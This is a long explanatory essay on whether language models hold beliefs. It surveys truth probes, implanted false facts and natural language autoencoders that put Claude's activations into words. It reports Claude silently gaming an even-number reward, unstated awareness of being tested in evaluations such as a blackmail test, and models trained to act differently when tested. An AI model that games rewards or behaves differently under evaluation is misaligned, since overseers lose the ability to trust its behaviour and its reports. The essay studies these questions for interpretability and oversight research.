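One thing carries information about another if knowing the first helps us predict the second. The number of rings in a tree trunk, for example, carries information about the tree's age. By this standard, the pattern carries information about the user's nationality. But the model's activations probably also carry information about how many commas the letter contains, and it would be odd to say the model has beliefs about commas.

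If information were all that mattered, it would also be hard to see how a belief could be false. Suppose the pattern appears for Polish users too. It then carries the information that the user is Russian or Polish, which is true of every Polish user, although a belief that the user is Russian would be false. How the model uses the pattern can help us decide which of the two it represents. If the pattern leads the model to suggest a Cyrillic keyboard to a Polish user, which is no help in writing Polish, it makes sense to say that the model has mistaken the user for a Russian.

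A model's use of an internal state isn't enough to make that state a belief either. A pattern might lead the model to suggest Cyrillic keyboards but appear at random, as often for Spaniards as for Russians. It would have some of the effects of a belief about the user without responding to anything about them. People sometimes hold groundless beliefs, but if all of a model's states were like this, its beliefs could not explain why it ever got anything right.

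In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann give an example of a person who is a source of accurate information but does not use it. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle, whose tips are always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they are not his beliefs, because he follows his own tips when he buys shares. Similarly, a tool might extract accurate answers from a model's activations even though the model never acts on those answers.

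### How a probe for truth works

Most attempts to find beliefs inside models have used probes that separate true statements from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained one like this:

1. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, each with a label saying which it was.
2. They fed each statement to a model and recorded the activation at its last token in one layer. Information in these models only flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activation is the one that can reflect the whole statement.
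3. Using 1,116 of the statements, they adjusted the probe until it gave numbers near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
4. They tested it on the other 478.

The probe's formula is

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* contains one weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number in *h* − *μ* by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1. The activations in the main experiment had 4,096 numbers each, but two are enough for an example. If *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *h* − *μ* is (2, −1), the total is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and *p* is about 0.92. Geometrically, *w* is an arrow, often called a truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it the activation lies.

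Researchers often score a probe by the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that rates every false statement above every true one scores 0.

The probe's output of 0.92 shows how confidently one can predict the label from the activation. This may be quite different from how confident the model is because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training rewards the probe, not the model, for accurate probabilities.

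A truth probe also requires a statement. To find out whether the model believes that the user is Russian, a researcher would have to put "The user is Russian" into the model's input. Like asking a question, this might create the belief the researcher meant to detect. The wording can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Researchers can apply a probe for a particular property, such as Heidari and colleagues' probe for tests, to a conversation without adding anything to it, but they need to have thought of the property in advance.

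### Four criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. Researchers can measure this by counting a probe's correct readings on settled questions, and a representation fails if the probe does no better than guessing. Herrmann and Levinstein don't deny that a believer can be wrong about a lot, but they ask for accuracy because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones.

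The early probes seemed to do well on new subjects. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, then tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, the probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time, depending on the subject and layer.

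**Coherence.** If the representation marks a statement as true, it should mark the statement's negation as false. It should also mark two sentences that mean the same thing the same way. We can check this even when we don't know whether the statement is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's credence that it's even and credence that it's odd should add up to 1.

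Azaria and Mitchell's method failed this test. Levinstein and Herrmann found that its probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Training on the original scientific statements and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%. The probes had presumably learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not". For example, a probe that responded to whether two terms belong together would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

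Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to train probes on coherence itself, without telling them which statements were true. If a probe gives a statement the number *p*₊ and its negation *p*₋, their method penalises it by

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but it also pushes answers towards 0 and 1, whatever the model's own confidence. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 get a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 get only 0.0001. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, the penalties were tiny, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which produces coherent answers regardless of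 whether the sentences are true.

More recent work has largely explained the failure on negations. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost 0 on negated statements because they labeled true ones false and false ones true. Probes in the middle layers labeled them correctly. The model seems to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence only after the early layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on simple statements worked on logical transformations of those statements, but only in more capable models.

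Models' internal representations of truth are still incoherent in other ways. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), superficial changes in how a statement is presented make its truth harder to read from a model's activations, even if the model usually answers the question correctly. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that irrelevant context shifts a sentence's position along the truth direction.

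**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading internal states should work for cities, numbers and everything else. This can be tested by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes transferred between tests of factual recall but generally failed on new kinds of task. Poulis and colleagues found that counting alone could make a probe transfer poorly. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained a fair amount of information about which were true. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the same statements.

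In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures do not rule out a general truth direction. They trained probes on five types of statement, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and moral judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one type generally worked on the others, but it did little better than guessing when the model gave up its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on everything together, including these cases, did well throughout. A general direction therefore existed, even though training on one type of statement had not found it.

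Of the four criteria, uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself. A model could represent the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and describe the criterion as pragmatic. Without uniformity, we could not use a probe trained on questions we can answer to learn what a model believes about questions we can't.

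Under the **use** criterion, the model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. If no change to the representation affects its advice, the representation fails the criterion.

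Such experiments have had mixed results. *Truth-value judgment in language models* reports that moving a premise along the truth direction also moves related conclusions, roughly as expected if the model draws inferences from the premise. Ying and colleagues tried to steer a smaller Llama model's answers to 1,024 factual questions. Pushing its activations along most of the directions specific to one subject made right answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, but pushing along the general direction made them slightly less likely. This may be partly because the questions were all factual, while the general direction also reflected cases of agreeing with the user. Still, the general direction best met the uniformity criterion and did poorly on use. It may be a blend of more specific directions that is convenient for researchers but plays no part in producing the model's answers.

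### Answers a model ranks first but never writes

A model might have information about a fact and be unable to use it even to answer a direct question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions about whom someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. For each question, they took the model's default answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another model marked the answers as right or wrong.

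They then scored each answer in four ways. Three scores used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a linear probe trained on the model's activations for other questions and answers. For each score, they defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher.

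One question asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
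| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks the right answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

This was an extreme example, but the probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it detected 40% more knowledge than the best of those scores, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

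The probe probably hadn't just learned which answers Gemma tends to give. The right answers in its training data were ones Gemma gave by default, so a probe that had learned this would have ranked answers Gemma never writes last. The researchers also kept the test questions out of the probe's training data. The information about the bus therefore seems to have come from Gemma.

Gemma may not have *believed* that Volvo Buses makes the B58. The probe gave that answer 0.465, the highest score on the list, but this still made it more likely wrong than right. Knowledge in this sense is an ability to rank answers, and someone can rank a suspect first without believing that the suspect is guilty. There is also little sign that Gemma used the information. It mostly wrote "BMW", and when asked directly it rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses". Gemma could be like the uncle, with the probe as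 the forecaster. We would have better evidence of a belief if Gemma relied on the information elsewhere, for example by recommending a Volvo dealer to someone who needed parts for a B58. Gekhman and colleagues left such related facts for later work.

### Truth, common opinion and the author's view

Even a probe that has passed every test so far might not be detecting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could have learned to detect instead of truth, such as being true and easy to check online, or being believed by most Westerners. Researchers can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements these properties nearly always coincide with truth. The worry is also plausible because models learn by predicting what people write, and for that purpose it is often more useful to know what people say than what is true.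 If a writer thinks the Earth is flat, a good prediction of their next sentence depends on that opinion.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need cases in which they come apart. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three sets of them for testing eight earlier probes:

- In one set, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, so that a false answer became more likely than a true one.
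- In another, the model played a character with a private false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The instructions left open whether she would ever say so.
- In the last, the false answer followed an instruction and the true one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model would give "[11]" or "(13)".

All eight probes failed on at least one of the three test sets. Many tracked how likely an answer was, or whether it obeyed instructions. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed on all three sets. This suggests that models represent something closer to truth, and that the earlier probes missed it because of their training data.

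It is still unclear whether the new probe tracks what the model believes, what is true, or what reference books say. Von Klinski and colleagues treat a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says when acting as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they dropped any question the assistant got wrong. In the remaining cases, the model's default belief is always true and nearly always matches reference books, so these cases can't show which of the three the probe tracks.

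Role-play is another way to separate a model's view from an author's. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They probed falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on 300 answers in character made it play the part convincingly but raised the reading for these falsehoods by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by them just 14% of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the reading by 0.124, and the model then stood by the falsehoods 62% of the time.

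So the probe's scores mostly did not reflect the character's opinions when the model was only playing a part. But the falsehoods still scored 0.43 after the lighter training, which implies that they had scored about 0.38 before it, already more than a third of the way from false to true. They may be less obviously false than the statements used to set the scale, or the probe may give higher scores to claims that many people once made.

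*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a case in which the role a model was playing did affect probe readings. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Probe readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about the conversation's subject reversed, so true answers registered as false. A probe reading taken during a conversation may therefore partly reflect what the conversation treats as true.

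### Facts that training implants

If a model came to believe something false that hardly anyone says, a probe that tracked its beliefs would give a different reading from one that tracked truth or common opinion. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to produce such beliefs. They chose 24 false claims, from plausible ones about recent events to absurd ones, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. For each claim, they had a model write 40,000 documents that presented it as fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

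For comparison, they also tried to implant each claim by editing the model's weights directly and by prompting. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 sets of persuasive instructions and used the most effective set.

One implanted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). To test how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentioned the claim, but the right answer to each depended on whether it was true. The trained and prompted models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, while the models with edited weights mostly did not. Training on paraphrases of a single text instead of varied documents worked about as well when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well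 when they asked about its consequences.

The difference between training and prompting appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained models usually kept it and sometimes argued to Claude that it was true. Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, use up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference in a test with six claims. The exceptions were absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity. A model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

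For most claims other than the absurd ones, an ordinary truth probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, in both the trained and the prompted models. This is some evidence against the view that such probes track truth or common opinion in the outside world. It doesn't quite show that they track belief, because the 40,000 training documents also change what is commonly said in the text the model has learned from. The prompted models also stopped asserting many of the claims under pressure, so a classification of "true" doesn't guarantee a settled belief.

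Slocum and colleagues also gave a smaller model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained a stricter probe to find any direction that would separate the false from the true. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Its successes do not show that the model disbelieved those claims, because the documents for false claims contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

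On the whole, the trained models provide the best evidence in these experiments that a language model can have something like a belief. The plausible claims affected tasks that never mentioned them, persisted when challenged with arguments, and resembled genuine knowledge in the models' internal states. The evidence is strong because it combines these three results. With the ordinary probe alone, the researchers could not have told the trained models from the prompted ones.

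### Representing something without believing it

A model can represent that p, use the representation, and still not believe that p. As with Chalmers's example of "Kill humans", the content alone does not determine the attitude. Suppose the researcher's pattern does have the content that the user is Russian. The model might be supposing this to see whether it explains why the user leaves out articles. It might be keeping track of what someone else in the conversation thinks. If the user had asked for help in passing as Russian, the representation might be part of a goal.

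Slocum and colleagues tested a supposition by telling a model to *pretend* that a false claim was true. It answered open questions much as a believer would, but did this poorly when also told to examine its reasoning. A person who is playing along likewise drops the pretence when asked what they really think. Nora's belief that 7 × 6 is 13 is an example of someone else's view. To play her well, the model has to represent that she believes this, and may have to work out what follows from it, without getting its own arithmetic wrong.

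Friedman and Duede (2026) strengthen this point in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* with a state even closer to belief, which they call acceptance, following the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A hiker might think a river is probably safe to wade but plan her route as if it isn't, because she would rather take a detour than risk drowning. Acceptance like hers fits with the rest of a person's plan, can concern any subject and guides action, so it could meet the criteria of coherence, uniformity and use. It might even meet the criterion of accuracy if most of what she accepts is true.

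Friedman and Duede argue that belief and acceptance differ in how they respond to change. Belief should follow the evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If the river were only ankle-deep at its deepest, the hiker might stop accepting that it was unsafe without changing her estimate of the chance of slipping. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, because its training labels contain no information about stakes.

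In the blackmail test, Claude might have believed that the scene was staged, or it might only have accepted this, treating the scene as staged because that seemed the safer assumption. Experimenters could distinguish the two by varying the strength of the evidence and the harm a mistake would do, one at a time. The results would suggest belief if Claude treated the scene as staged whenever the evidence was good, and acceptance if it did so only when one kind of mistake would be very harmful.

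Stability across situations is an imperfect test of belief, since people too may have different beliefs in different contexts. The model that used the false law of gravity in its calculations and rejected it as a critic might have accepted the law just for solving problems, or it might have had two conflicting beliefs. We would need to see it in more situations to tell which.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because they think behavior tells us too little. Models have no clear preferences, and we can't pay them to be honest. Friedman and Duede's argument doesn't remove these difficulties, and probes would still be useful if we accepted it. Experimenters could record a probe's readings in every version of the blackmail test and see whether the readings change with the evidence or with the stakes. They would also need to check what Claude did in each version, because a reading could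 follow the evidence perfectly and still, like the accurate forecasts drawn from the uncle's tips, not be something Claude ever acted on.

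## Tools that put a model's activations into words

Researchers have to choose in advance what a probe will measure, so they won't build one to test whether a model takes an English-speaking user to be Russian unless they already suspect it does. The thought log that Chalmers proposes would also include attitudes nobody had thought to look for.

For the form of its entries, Chalmers goes back to Lewis's 1974 discussion of Karl. Slightly rearranged, an entry would look like this:

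Karl believes, to degree *d*, at time *t*, the proposition that the sentence "___" of our language expresses in context *c*.

Lewis also allowed "desires" in place of "believes". The form includes a context because a sentence like "This is a test" expresses different propositions in different situations. An entry for the blackmail test might be "This instance of Claude believes, to degree 0.7, at the start of its reply, the proposition that the sentence 'The scene is staged' expresses." To write this entry, we would need to know whose attitude it was, whether it was a belief, how strong it was, when Claude had it, and what its content was.

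Chalmers judged in 2025 that no existing technique was both broad and reliable enough to read a model's beliefs from its activations. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, could show that the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge was active, but not what the model believed about the bridge. Another method used three probes to detect names, countries, and which name went with which country. It could produce whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only about where people live.

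### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The decoder that produced the line about a "constructed scenario" is a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built it. An autoencoder compresses data and then tries to restore the original from the compressed version. This one compresses an activation into a short English text.

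The decoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages.
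3. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.
4. An algorithm compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to make the difference smaller, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small differences.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, the error is

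‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the two lists. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and *R*(*z*) is (0.5, 0.9), the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The researchers turn the average error into a score, on which 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

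The reconstructor receives only the description, so whatever it gets right about a particular activation must come from that text. But the text need not be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the verbalizer did start writing garbled text while the score kept rising.

To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude the beginning of a text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict what came next. Later in training, they penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from the style of these summaries. The verbalizer therefore starts out by imitating Claude's guesses about what another model is thinking, and the researchers admit that their instructions steered Claude towards certain kinds of answers.

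### The user taken for a Russian speaker

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user wrote at three in the morning, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to describe the model's activations at different points in the message. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", when there was no obvious clue pointing to Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

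The next analysis covered five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages, one per conversation. In each, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it, and they hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

This suggested that the training data might have included examples in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to infer which language an English prompt had originally been written in. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

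The descriptions contained real information about the model, since they led the researchers to a fault they could confirm independently. It is less clear whether the model believed the user was Russian. The faulty examples would have taught it which language to answer in, so its activations might have represented only that the reply should be in Russian. We could test this by making the model reply in English and checking whether it still treated the user as Russian in other ways, such as by explaining English idioms or suggesting a Russian-speaking counsellor.

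### Changing a reward into a penalty

Natural language autoencoders also let researchers edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a prompt that contained a line of code rewarding even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the code, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations included both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test.

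The researchers changed what Claude seemed to think about the reward in four steps:

1. They took the description of the activation at the end of the code, where information about the reward was especially strong.
2. They changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized".
3. They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other. This gave them a list of numbers representing the edit.
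4. They averaged these lists over five descriptions, added a multiple of the result to Claude's activation at that one token, and let Claude answer.

Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding random numbers to the activation had less effect, and Claude still always answered with a number, so the edit had not simply disrupted the model.

An earlier experiment was harder to interpret. Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but the edit may just have made those words more likely. Changing "reward" to "penalty" could not have worked this way, because neither word is a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a "latent belief about the situation" that influenced Claude's choice.

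Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker interpretation, that Claude may have responded as if the prompt had said even numbers were penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affected Claude's choice, but not whether the state was a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give certain answers.

These possibilities often overlap, because a model that reads that even numbers are penalised will usually believe it. But it could represent what the code says while doubting that the code is in use. Experimenters could test this by telling Claude that the code was out of date. If the state represented only what the code said, it should stay the same, whereas a belief about the actual reward should weaken.

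Small changes to the prompt also affected how often Claude gave even numbers, and the result did not seem reproducible through Claude's public interface. The experiment is therefore better evidence that editing descriptions can work than that Claude generally has unstated beliefs about rewards.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text a model has read. For instance, when the text was about Korean historical records, a description referred to a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeats Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%.

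Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one. The effect of deletion was too unreliable to help much with individual claims. In practice, the researchers look for repeated themes and don't rely on any single sentence.

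By this standard, there is good evidence that the model represented something Russian, because the theme kept recurring. The "constructed scenario" line from the blackmail test would be weak evidence on its own, but the researchers report other signs of evaluation awareness in the same conversation.

These checks covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. We can't check claims about what the model suspects by reading the text, so we don't know whether they are more or less accurate.

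*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a further reason for caution. The researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. For one autoencoder, they told Claude to make every statement in the initial training summaries false. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as one trained on normal summaries, scoring 0.68 versus 0.70, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with normal summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

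One likely explanation is that most of the useful information was in the last passage of each description, which dealt with the final token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on last passages scored 0.67.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial summary. Because the sentence never varied, it didn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, and it soon disappeared from the descriptions. But a false claim can remain if it varies with the text in a way the reconstructor can use.

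Šekrst and Geld explain the general problem by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it truly. Everyone in an office may know who "Tiny" is even though he is the tallest person there. Similarly, the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the right activation from a false description.

This also limits the comparison between belief reports and temperature readings, because a label can identify something without measuring it. A library shelf number, for example, identifies a book but doesn't indicate its length. A good reconstruction score shows only that descriptions can identify activations. The penalty experiment is better evidence that they can do more, because changing a description's meaning led to a corresponding change in what Claude did.

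The score also applies to a whole description, which may mix true and false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks separately whether each claim is true of the activation.

A decoder is easier to judge when the experimenters know the answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to play a version of Taboo, in which they gave clues to a secret word but never said it. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and used an autoencoder to describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the secret word. Subtracting should remove much of what both models could work out from the text, so the word probably came from what the trained model had learned. This is good evidence that a decoder can find a word a model is withholding, although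 a word such as "moon" is not a proposition, as "The secret word is *moon*" would be.

### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. They chose 16 evaluations, seven of Claude's alignment and nine of its capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model's judgement 97% of the time.

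On this measure, the rate of awareness was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the measure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers treat 4% as roughly the level of background noise, but two transcripts are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate of false alarms could easily be 10%, so a measured rate only slightly above 5% means little.

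The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers look at. Suppose false alarms occur independently, with the same small probability *q* at each token. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tokens is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A measured rate of 4% over 50 tokens would rise to about 15% over 200 tokens, even if the model hadn't changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is arbitrary and that the measure isn't calibrated. A measured rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time, or that it has a credence of 0.2 that it is being tested.

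The measure can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude said it was being tested. A random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the remark did not mention a test. Since the decoder can miss a belief even as Claude states it, its failure to detect an unstated belief is weak evidence that Claude lacks it.

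The researchers also accept that Claude's belief "is unobservable", so they have nothing to compare the measure with directly. They instead tested whether it rose and fell when Claude should have been more or less likely to think it was being tested. They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The measured rate was generally higher in evaluations than in real conversations.
- **Changing the activations.** The researchers compared activations for a prompt saying that Claude was being tested with those for a similar prompt that didn't say this. Adding the difference to Claude's activations raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
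- **Making tests more realistic.** Claude rewrote the prompts from 11 evaluations to resemble real use. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a request from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness support this objection. One mentioned "a complex GPQA-style question", GPQA being a benchmark of difficult science questions. A student might paste such a question into a chat, so a model could recognise the style without believing it was being tested. Rewriting the question to sound more natural would remove both the style and the evidence of a test.

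The experiment on activations doesn't settle this either, because it shows only that the decoder detects something about tests when researchers put it into the activations, not that Claude had formed a belief by itself. A better experiment would separate the style of a question from evidence about who is asking, for example by giving Claude a benchmark question along with strong evidence that it came from a real student. The two flagged coding conversations are a small natural experiment of this sort. They were about tests, but Claude was not being tested, and the measure counted them as showing awareness of being tested.

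Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a reference for checking decoders. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include a special marker in its final response whenever it recognised an evaluation, but to keep both the marker and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. Researchers can then run a decoder on the activations from the reasoning and see whether its output agrees with the marker. Changing how strongly the system prompt suggested that the conversation was an evaluation had a large effect on the marker, so the marker seems to track the idea of evaluation fairly well.

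The marker depends on training and might also respond partly to style. It is also an output, so a model that uses it has expressed its belief in a kind of code. The method is therefore more useful for testing decoders than for finding beliefs that ordinary models don't express.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tests whether a model's awareness of being tested can affect what it does without the model mentioning it. The researchers used a model trained to behave differently in tests, and separated a direction in its activations associated with recognising the situation from one associated with choosing an action. Pushing the activations along a recognition direction made the model behave more as it would in a test, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned testing. This shows that unstated awareness can influence behaviour, at least when researchers create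 it artificially.

### Words a model is poised to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a simpler kind of decoder. It estimates which words an activation would tend to make the model say, either immediately or later on. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change each number in the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
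2. Average these tables over many tokens in a thousand texts.
3. Multiply the activation of interest by the average table. This gives an estimate of its typical effect on the final layer.
4. Apply the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, the average table for layer ℓ is

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*,

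where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activation in layer ℓ at token *t*, and E means the average over tokens and texts. The lens applied to an activation *h* is then

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ *h*)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* contains the weights that turn the final layer's output into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

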